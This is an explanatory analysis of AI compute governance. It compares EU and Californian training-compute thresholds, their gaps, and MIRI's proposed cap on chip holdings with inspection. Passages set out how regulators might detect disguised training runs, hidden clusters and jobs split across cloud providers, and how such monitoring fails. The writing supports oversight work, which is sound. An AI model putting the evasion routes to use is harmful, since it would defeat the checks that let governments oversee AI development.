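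Training-compute thresholds don't affect most developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10²³ operations, about ten times as many as are on the list of models above 10²⁵. Epoch AI also looked for models above 10²⁵ that generate still images or audio, play games or work with biological data, and found none.

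Training-compute thresholds apply equally to owned and rented chips. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-4.5 in a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, based on evidence Epoch AI used to estimate the model's cost. The training operations count towards the model's total as they would if OpenAI owned the data centre.

The next table compares the estimated training compute of eight models with the two legal thresholds. The first two estimates come from Scher and colleagues at MIRI, and the others come from Epoch AI.

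| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Inflection-2 | 10²⁵ | Borderline | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Disputed |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Probably |
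| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

### A filter or a measure of risk?

Inflection-2, a 2023 model, is right at the European training-compute threshold. DeepSeek-R1 came out more than a year later and is much better at reasoning, but took less than half as much compute to train. Cases like this support the critics who think lawmakers chose the wrong measure.

According to *Beyond Training*, Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. She also objected that thresholds ignore the ways developers can improve a model's performance at inference, and warned that they could quickly become obsolete.

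Heim and Koessler answered her the same year. They agree that compute is a crude proxy, but argue that she overlooks the threshold's role as a first filter and describes the existing laws inaccurately. They point out that other regulators use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although a platform's size is only a rough guide to the harm it might do.

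Heim and Koessler conclude that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and more provisional duties. A regulator could require precautions from every developer above the threshold, but should let a developer drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. They add that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. For example, whether a hiring system discriminates depends largely on how an employer uses it, and a small model can infringe copyright just as a large one can.

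*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly distinguishes registration rules, where errors mostly create paperwork, from rules that stop companies from releasing a model. It argues that compute and cost may be the only usable proxies until governments can evaluate AI risks well themselves.

Experts surveyed about thresholds for AI systems were most divided over whether some thresholds should use training compute. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 of the 379 people invited took part. The statement that some thresholds should use training compute had an average rating of 0.28, close to neutral, with a standard deviation of 0.97. Respondents agreed much more strongly that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable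 risks (average rating 1.20).

Respondents leaned towards using compute to identify systems that need further scrutiny (0.68). Those from the private sector were slightly against it (−0.17), while the rest were in favour (0.79). Companies may dislike a rule that would apply to them, or they may know from experience that compute is only loosely related to risk. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, three considered compute thresholds sufficient on their own, four strongly opposed them and 26 wanted to combine them with other kinds of threshold.

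The experts answered the survey between mid-September and mid-October 2024, just as developers were learning to improve models much more through post-training. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how experts have viewed thresholds since.

### Capable models below the line

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B were trained with at most half the compute of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a twentieth of California's. Anyone can download either model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, also fell below the EU threshold because of their size. None of these models automatically falls into the EU's more strictly regulated class.

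General compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. Epoch AI found no biological model above 10²⁵, so a threshold at that level would not cover any that could help someone design a pathogen. The 2023 executive order addressed this with a separate, much lower threshold for models trained on biological data. Heim and Koessler expect other rules written for particular uses or dangers to cover part of the risk from small models.

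The best argument for the thresholds is that large models usually reach a new capability first. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that careful work on the largest models could give society time to develop safety practices and defences before the same capabilities spread. How much time depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves three- to tenfold a year, as estimated, a training run using a tenth of the compute can produce the same capability one to two years later.

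Evidence of risk from a larger model does not by itself impose any duties on the developer of a smaller one. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, but only after noticing and assessing it. California's law gives officials no such power.

### When a newer model takes less compute

For most of OpenAI's history, each numbered generation of GPT took about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5, although it performed better on many useful tasks, including coding.

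The reason was a change in post-training, which had long taken only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use far more compute effectively in post-training "reasoning" models. According to Epoch AI, a developer could then cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. The estimate is rough, based on limited data, and varies by benchmark.

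Suppose a model once needed 5 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 5 × 10²³ of post-training. With the new methods, it would need only 5 × 10²⁴ operations of pre-training and the same post-training. The total falls from five times the European threshold to about half of it, though the model is just as capable. European and Californian law both count post-training, but they weight every operation equally, however much capability it adds.

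Epoch AI's article gives no figure for GPT-5, and outside estimates disagree even about GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which it inferred from benchmark scores. To estimate the cost, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the low ends of both ranges give about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, with 16-bit numbers and 35% utilisation.

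If the lower estimate is right, GPT-5's training compute was below California's threshold, but it was below the EU's only if it was less than a sixth of GPT-4.5's. If the higher estimate is right, GPT-5 could be above or below California's threshold.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The EU leaves failed experiments out of a model's compute total, so much of this growth would not appear there.

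In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You explains why a company with many chips might avoid a giant training run. He estimates that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 GPUs, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000. Committing around half of them for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", he says, because OpenAI needed them to serve users and run experiments.

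The fall in training compute may have been temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute for reasoning models could grow tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training within eight months, and any further growth would make the whole training run noticeably larger. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, though it saw possible obstacles, such as a shortage of good training data.

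Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. They argued that research on scaling laws concerned pre-training, that post-training used too little compute to make much difference, and that measuring compute again for every fine-tuned version would be burdensome. The argument about post-training's size fails if post-training keeps growing. The burden of repeated measurement is still a concern, though the EU has partly addressed it by exempting most companies that modify someone else's model.

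Legislators could also set a separate, lower threshold for post-training. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's draft sets a figure for post-training, at a tenth of the general limit.

### Learning from another model

A small model can learn from the outputs of a large one and acquire abilities that would otherwise take much more training. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's training-compute total should include the compute used to train the large one. The EU excludes that compute but usually counts the compute used to generate the outputs.

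When a larger model helps to train a smaller one, neither counting nor leaving out the larger model's training compute is fully satisfactory. If it is left out, a capable model can have a modest total. But one large model may help to train dozens of smaller ones, and if each had to include all of the larger model's training compute, nearly all of them would exceed the threshold, even those with little ability. Such a total would measure the computation behind a smaller model but not how much the model had learned.

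Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a model learned in this way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that no larger or more expensive model played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, but that figure doesn't show whether another model was involved. Heim and Koessler propose testing what models can do as a second step, which would reveal dangerous abilities regardless of where they came from. But a model below the threshold would be tested only if another rule requires it or an official selects it.

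### More computation at inference

Developers and users can improve a finished model's answers by giving it more computation for each question. The model may reason for longer, or produce many answers from which a program selects the best. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* describes a common pattern in which each tenfold increase in computation raises accuracy by about the same amount. The technique is older than today's language models. DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo Zero, was much stronger when it searched through possible moves than when it relied on its trained network alone.

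The computation a model uses when answering does not count towards a training threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this computation could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it. In *Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. A capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that can reason at length or try repeatedly.

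Most techniques for using extra inference compute eventually stop improving results, and researchers need considerable time to get past such a plateau. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* expresses doubt that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. But it also reproduces a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, in which performance kept rising as inference compute increased 10,000-fold.

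Cost also limits the danger. A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money for every question. A small model that needs 10,000 times the usual computation to match a larger one is therefore of little use for answering millions of questions, though it might be good enough for someone with a single valuable or dangerous problem to solve.

If inference counted toward the training total, whether a model exceeded the threshold would depend on how people used it, since one customer may let it work for a second and another for hours. The developer could not know this before training. As a possible compromise, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping a threshold of 10²⁶ for pre-training and adding a lower one alongside it. This would bring more models under regulation, including some from smaller companies.

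Ansari would keep training thresholds to screen models and regulate inference separately. He examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference, and judged that major providers already use the technology needed for fifteen. None would be adequate against a highly capable state running its own models, and his ratings do not cover people who run models on their own computers. Cloud companies could check who their customers are, as some proposals would require for training. But inference is a constant stream of small requests rather than a few long jobs, and monitoring each request would intrude much more on users' privacy.

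### More models above the line each year

A fixed threshold also catches more models as large training runs become common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts that 165 models (range 103 to 306) will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 will have passed 10²⁶. Epoch AI expects around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its two alternative scenarios for 2030 give 61 and 528.

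Both forecasts date from the spring of 2025, before GPT-5 was released. In its main scenario, Epoch AI assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. A few months later, it noted that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If companies keep using their chips for purposes other than larger training runs, the forecasts may be too high for the next few years.

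Heim and Koessler give good reasons both to raise a training-compute threshold and to lower it. Regulators should raise it if models just above it turn out to be harmless or smaller companies start to cross it, and lower it if better methods make smaller training runs more dangerous. Reasons to raise and lower it may arise at once, and a single number cannot exempt smaller companies while also covering their more capable models.

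Heim and Koessler therefore suggest combining training compute with other measures, such as capability tests or the number of users. "Effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in methods, would track risk better than raw compute but is much harder to measure. None of these alternatives is as easy to obtain before training begins as raw compute.

### Figures that only developers have

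A threshold works only if the regulator finds out how much compute a developer used to train a model. The EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that these governments have no independent technical way to tell whether developers have disclosed every relevant training run. Epoch AI's public list can't reveal undisclosed runs, because it includes only models that companies have announced.

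Estimates of training compute are often uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative. It names another 22 models that it believes are below 10²⁵ FLOP, but it can't confidently rule out that they exceed it.

When developers disclose too little about a model, Epoch AI often estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose training compute it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, one of the test models, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it. A regulator that relied on outside estimates would make similar mistakes with models near the threshold.

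Heim and Koessler argue that cloud companies could verify the figures. These companies can see how much computation a customer uses without looking at the training data or the model's design. This would help with developers that rent chips, but Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, where no outside provider keeps a record.

Fines in the EU and whistleblower protections in California give developers some reason to be honest, and a large training run involves many people, any of whom might reveal it. But these measures depend on somebody suspecting that a figure is wrong or that a company has hidden a run. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the strongest support of all 98 statements, with an average score of 1.56.

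## What does a cap on chip holdings catch and miss?

A cap on chip holdings does not require anyone to count training operations. It applies to any large stock of chips, whatever the owner uses them for, so it covers much of the computing that training thresholds leave out, but also climate simulations and customer-service chatbots. It misses anything people can do with only a few chips.

### Computing that training thresholds leave out

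A company that owns 100,000 H100s could use them to answer customers' questions and run experiments that fail without adding to any model's training total under the EU's counting rules. It could also improve twenty models through reinforcement learning and keep each below the threshold, because the law counts every model separately. In all these cases, MIRI's draft would require the company to declare the data centre and admit inspectors.

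A cap also still applies when developers shift computation from one stage to another. A change like the one between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 can move a model below a training threshold, but the company's chips still count toward the cap.

A cap on chip holdings counts idle chips as well as those in use. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for H100s, 10,000 of them could perform 10²⁴ operations, the total at which the draft bans training, in about 28 hours. A regulator who relies on reports of training therefore has almost no time to discover a concealed run. With a register of large clusters, officials would at least know beforehand which buildings to watch.

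### Telling training from inference

An inspector who knows that a building holds 50,000 chips can't tell from that number alone whether they are running an existing model or training a new one. A cap that allows large holdings in monitored facilities therefore needs a rule about how the chips may be used and a way to check that it is followed.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, restricting inference and restricting post-training as separate abilities. Governments may need all three, depending on which models already exist. If somebody has already trained a dangerous model, for example, governments also have to control its use. MIRI's draft mainly distinguishes training, which it limits, from the use of existing models, which it allows.

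Inspectors could look for signs of training without reading the data on the chips, because power consumption, network traffic and memory use differ between kinds of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that used such measurements to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. If the software were wrong equally often about training and other work, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every 1,000 harmless jobs. Its accuracy was measured under cooperative conditions, and nobody had systematically tested it against an owner who disguises training.

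Power readings alone are much less informative. They can reveal a large computing job, but a climate simulation or financial model can look the same as AI training. The paper found no published figures on how often power readings would cause false alarms.

According to MIRI's summary of its 2026 workshop papers, two members of its governance team built a classifier that detects training from signals such as a chip's memory use and power consumption. They also describe a way to build classifiers that recognise disguised training.

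A second approach is to rerun a sample of the work that the owner has declared. This works only if the owner hands over the real inputs. Another of the papers therefore proposes a device on every cable into and out of the facility that records a fingerprint of the data, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. Auditors could later ask the owner to resend an input and compare the codes without seeing the data.

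Repeating a calculation on AI chips can give different results, because small differences in hardware and software affect the arithmetic. If inspectors had to accept approximate matches, an owner could hide information in the discrepancies. A third paper shows that inspectors can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, even on different hardware, if they know the details of the owner's setup. This removes one obstacle to checking inference, but a data centre would still need trusted equipment to record what went in and out.

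Chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they exist for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Until then, the draft relies on on-site inspectors and physical restrictions, which could limit the chips' memory bandwidth as well as the connections between them.

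Inspectors who could tell training from inference still would not know whether the inference was harmless. Developers use inference to produce synthetic training data and the outputs they score in reinforcement learning, and a capable model could help design its successor. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much in this way, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer models kept improving before an agreement. Inspectors would then have to know what people were asking a model to do, which is much more intrusive than measuring power and network traffic. Scher (2025) acknowledged in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that benign and dangerous uses of AI are hard to tell apart.

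### Using chips without owning them

If a law limited only how many chips each company could own, a developer could own none and still train the world's largest model on rented ones. Training thresholds avoid this problem because they count the operations used in training, whether the chips are owned or rented.

MIRI's draft avoids this problem by regulating the facility. Every cluster above the limit must be in a declared data centre, whoever owns or rents the chips, and inspectors check the customers' work along with the owner's. Customers in countries outside the agreement could still rent chips in member countries, since those chips would be monitored. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals as a possible further step.

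Cloud companies already collect much of the information inspectors would want. For billing, they record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, these records can be used for monitoring today. It also describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a regulatory threshold.

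But each cloud company sees only its own part of the work. A customer might split a large job among several companies or accounts so that no part attracts attention. Seferis and Fist (2026) examined this kind of evasion in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* and concluded that detecting it is probably feasible and practical. They also considered how future changes in AI workloads might defeat their method.

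Adding a chip cap with on-site inspection to a training-compute threshold helps most at companies with their own data centres, such as Google and Meta, because someone other than the developer would see how the chips are used.

### Work that needs few chips

Anyone who downloads a published model can run it on hardware below the cap. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model stored as 8-bit numbers. The cap would therefore offer little protection against a published model that was already dangerous.

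Barnett, Scher and Abecassis conclude that most plans for halting AI development also need to restrict the release of models and protect them against theft. They hope governments could leave consumer computers alone, but that might change if sufficiently advanced models had spread widely or if dangerous work came to need very little computation. They rate the technology for monitoring or restricting consumer computers at their lowest level of readiness, meaning that it lacks even a working prototype.

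Neither a cap on chip holdings nor a training-compute threshold makes it possible to recall a published model. But a law can require developers to meet certain conditions before releasing a model trained above a threshold, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. A cap on chips doesn't impose such conditions on its own.

More efficient training also reduces the number of chips a dangerous project would need. Scher and colleagues worry in particular about alternatives to deep learning, the method that uses large neural networks and underlies today's leading models. These alternatives might need far less computation, and the agreement "would not be robust to their success". A training-compute threshold would have the same weakness, because it also assumes that dangerous models take a lot of computation.

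The growing use of computation at inference might make chips harder to find. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* suggests that if developers improve models mainly by giving them more computation when they are used, they will have less need for power-intensive data centres. The chips could then presumably be spread across more, smaller buildings in more places.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that spreading training over many small sites weakens any limit based on cluster size. The recommended countermeasures include tracking chips and limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters.

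### How small a cluster can governments find?

MIRI expects governments to find the largest data centres easily but is much less confident that they will find small clusters. The table shows this assessment alongside MIRI's timetable for registering existing clusters and the time each cluster would need to reach 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for the general ban on training.

| Size in H100-equivalents | How easy to find, according to MIRI | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
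|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Day 1 | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult below this size | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 | 2 years |

Most of the deadlines fall shortly before a cluster of the size shown could finish a banned run. Larger clusters with the same deadline could finish much sooner. A cluster of 5,000 chips could finish in a little over two days but would not have to be on the register until day 10.

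Scher and colleagues also rate how well each search method works at each cluster size. For a government searching its own territory for clusters of 16, they rate sales records, inspections and interviews as somewhat useful but not reliable. They rate mandatory reporting as very useful at that size, but it works only if owners comply. These ratings imply that governments could not count on finding every cluster just above the cap, yet Scher and colleagues say the cap might have to fall to eight.

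Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers outside MIRI, similarly find that governments could detect most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners don't try to hide them, and that smaller facilities are much harder to detect. A facility with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container and has no distinctive outward features.

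In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was very small, and this test is the only analysis behind their figure of 10,000. They note that intelligence agencies may be able to do better than open research suggests.

Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, so governments could plausibly inspect them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, roughly the power that 100 H100s need. Officials would also have to distinguish these from millions of other commercial customers that use similar amounts of power.

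Sales records are a better guide to who bought chips than to where the chips are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

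Deliberate concealment makes all of this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be hard to hide. A site in this range could carry out a banned training run within hours or days. A ban on large training runs has the same problem, because inspectors can't check a run in a building they don't know about.

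The search would get easier over time if governments tracked every new chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory. Governments would then have to find only the chips sold before the agreement began, and these would gradually wear out. Most of them are in a few large data centres, so officials could register most chips quickly even if most clusters took much longer.

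Because detection has limits, a cap could start high and be lowered in stages. The notes to *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of the online treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, compare this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not prohibit underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. But a staged start would give governments more opportunity to hide chips in secret data centres before the lower limits applied.

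### Harmless computing above the cap

A holdings cap based on capacity applies regardless of what the chips are used for. MIRI's draft covers every supercomputer, including the many that scientists use to simulate the climate, molecules or new materials. A company that only runs a translation service on an existing model would also have to accept inspectors if it used more than 16 H100-equivalents. Neither use would count toward a training-compute threshold, because neither involves training a model.

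Military and intelligence agencies also have large computers for purposes unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues would use more automated checks at sensitive sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access. They admit that this could undermine support for the agreement if other owners considered it unfair. Inspection would also be lighter at sites where a government might most want to hide a secret project.

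Few hobbyists would exceed the cap. Matching 16 H100s would take at least 48 ordinary PCs, by MIRI's figures. But the draft also calls for governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so that nobody can build a large cluster from separately bought chips. Someone who buys two H100s for a private project could attract official attention while far below the cap, though the draft does not require them to register the chips.

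A small laboratory has more to lose, because it would depend on someone else's building and connection if it had to move its chips to a larger, monitored facility. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 chips would generally have to make this move, and governments might have to build new data-centre space first.

Scher and colleagues suggest making the move more attractive by subsidising electricity or letting owners sell their chips to the government. The US government could also take chips for public use if it paid fair compensation. These options all shift some of the cost from owners to taxpayers. Secure monitoring hardware might eventually make the move unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues think this is probably two to five years away, and existing chips would then need refitting.

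The draft allows exemptions from the training limits for clearly harmless work, such as medical technology. In the version led by the United States and China, either country could veto an exemption, so a medical project might depend on relations between them. Inspectors would also have to make sure that a developer with permission to train a medical model was not training a general-purpose one on the same chips.

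Exemptions for scientific computing raise similar questions. The draft would let officials restrict the number formats that chips can use. This might help because many simulations need more precise numbers than AI training does. But scientists also train AI models, for instance to forecast the weather, so a project's purpose does not always show which kind of computing it needs.

A higher cap would spare more of these owners. *A Narrow Path* would start regulating clusters that are as fast as about 100 H100s using 16-bit numbers, and Aguirre's essay would start at ten times that speed. Both proposals begin to regulate training at 10²⁵ operations. At 50% utilisation, the largest unregulated cluster would need more than six years to reach that total under *A Narrow Path*, and almost eight months under Aguirre's limits. MIRI wants to stop training runs a tenth as large, which 100 H100s could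 complete in four months using 8-bit numbers. The number of harmless owners a cap affects therefore depends largely on how small a training run it is meant to prevent.

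## Why do advocates of a ban want to control chips, and how strong are their reasons?

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence want to control chips mainly because they doubt that governments could otherwise enforce a ban on training. They want chip controls to support a limit on training rather than replace it. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the prohibition applies to training runs, and governments monitor chips to check that nobody breaks it. The main provision of an earlier draft treaty that Andrea Miotti worked on, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, was also a ban on developing AI systems above a set amount of computation.

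MIRI makes its case for controlling chips in several publications. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. A ban has to stop a dangerous training run before it happens, whereas existing laws allow the run and attach duties to it.
2. Nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it, so a limit has to apply to what goes into the training.
3. Rival governments will not trust each other's reports, but they can check chips, which are physical, expensive and available from only a few suppliers.
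4. Governments can switch off chips that they have located, which lengthens the time a country needs for breakout.
5. A limit that is too low costs some useful projects, but one that is too high could cost everyone's life.

Only the premises about trust and about switching chips off concern chips in particular. The others would support any strict limit on AI development.

### Stopping a run before it happens

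Once somebody has trained a model whose use could cause a catastrophe, governments have to control its use as well as any further training. Scher and colleagues expect this to require much more invasive monitoring. A model that could do AI research might also discover more efficient training methods, which would undo part of the effect of limits on hardware. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre adds that a company that has spent heavily on a model will be under great pressure to use it, and that somebody may leak or steal the model.

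Existing laws don't try to prevent such a model from being built. Aguirre criticises the EU's AI Act because it does not treat superintelligence as an unacceptable risk and restricts only what companies deploy in Europe, not what they develop.

He is right about the law, but this is a reason to ban training, not to control chips. California could keep its threshold of 10²⁶ operations and forbid training above it. Advocates of a ban need a further reason to control chips.

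Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer to stop AI development. They say that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and that delay makes a ban harder to enforce because chips spread and governments may start to build secret data centres. The argument about enforcement should partly persuade even people who think the danger is remote, since governments could register chips now and decide about a ban later.

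### Predicting what a model will be able to do

Developers can predict a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, fairly well. They train small models, plot how the loss falls as computation increases, and extend the curve to a larger model. But they cannot tell from the loss whether a model could help to build a weapon or carry out research. They would have to connect loss to test scores, and then test scores to real work. MIRI calls it notoriously difficult to design tests that match real work. The curve also holds only while training methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

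MIRI overstates the point slightly when it writes that we can know a model's capabilities only after training. Under its own draft, officials could examine copies of a model during a run and pause the run if they saw something worrying. A developer could therefore train in stages and test the model after each one. But tests often fail to reveal everything a model can do, and they may be a poor guide to what happens in real use.

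Uncertainty about capabilities also makes it hard to choose the limit. MIRI admits that its figure of 10²⁴ operations is a bet that nobody could train superintelligence with that much computation, using the methods and data available when the agreement begins. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. That is sensible if the danger is known to exist, but many critics doubt that AI development is heading for catastrophe, or expect some warning first.

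Training also depends on data, methods and skilled people, so regulators could limit one of these instead of computation. Aguirre argues that computation is the easiest input to govern because it requires hardware. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, send it across a border and change it instantly, but none of this is true of hardware. He compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

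### Restricting research as well

A limit on computation fails if better methods make up for the lost computation. MIRI accepts this, and on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* it advocates a research ban as well as a chip limit. Even without new large models, people could study the existing ones, learn something about how intelligence works and use it to invent more efficient algorithms.

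Scher and colleagues therefore propose that a technical body keep a list of approved training methods. Any training run above 10²² operations could use only listed methods, and inspectors would read the training code to check. The agreement would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

In a later post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI describes how these rules would apply abroad. Member countries would make it illegal for their people and companies to fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist the banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved to a non-member country to continue it would risk arrest. Governments would also interview researchers, place auditors in selected organisations, protect whistleblowers and pay former AI developers to do safer research.

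Many people who could tolerate inspectors in data centres will find a ban on some AI research harder to accept, because it would restrict what scientists may discuss, teach and publish. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that it is necessary in practice and point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. They hope to keep the ban narrow, though within AI it might have to be fairly broad.

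A research ban would also be harder to enforce than the limit on chips, because a new algorithm has no power supply or serial number. Scher and colleagues rely on the small number of people who can do this work, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. That would help much less if AI systems learned to do the research themselves, and MIRI acknowledges that widespread access to such systems would make the restrictions harder to verify. No one knows how much a research ban would slow progress, and Koopmanschap and Barten list this as a question for future work.

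The chip limit depends heavily on these research restrictions. At the rates of improvement researchers have estimated, a cap of 16 H100s would lose most of its effect within a few years if research continued. Someone who supports controlling chips but rejects a research ban should therefore expect the controls to delay superintelligence but not prevent it indefinitely.

### Can rivals check each other's chips?

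A ban in one country would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

An agreement between the United States and China would face deep distrust. Scher and colleagues expect that if countries handed over their chips voluntarily, each of the two would assume the other was hiding some. A rule based on developers' own reports of training would be even harder to trust, because a false number leaves no visible trace.

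Inspectors can count chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can make most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors can also recognise the chips by their unusually large amounts of that memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. They could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre without trusting anyone's records of training.

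Plan A, a separate proposal for a US-China deal, relies on the same idea. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the deal would be "trustless" because both countries would know where all the chips were, so neither could cheat.

This argument is too optimistic about chips already sold. Inspectors can only check buildings they know about, and small or deliberately hidden clusters are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity decides whether verification succeeds. They did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is the hardest part of the problem for rivals.

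The supply chain may not stay so concentrated either. China is building its own, and Scher and colleagues note that it already produces some notable AI chips. Their draft agreement would treat chip-making equipment more strictly than chips, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. A factory can keep producing chips for much longer than the few years a chip usually lasts.

Despite these weaknesses, this is the best reason to regulate chips in particular, because even a government that can hide some chips cannot easily make a large new supply in secret.

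### New powers for governments

Tracking chips would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposals to centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training and track researchers carry this risk. They propose to limit it by defining the authorities' powers narrowly, requiring transparency and dividing control among several countries.

Advocates of a ban also point to inspections that people already accept. Two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at each commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities worldwide.

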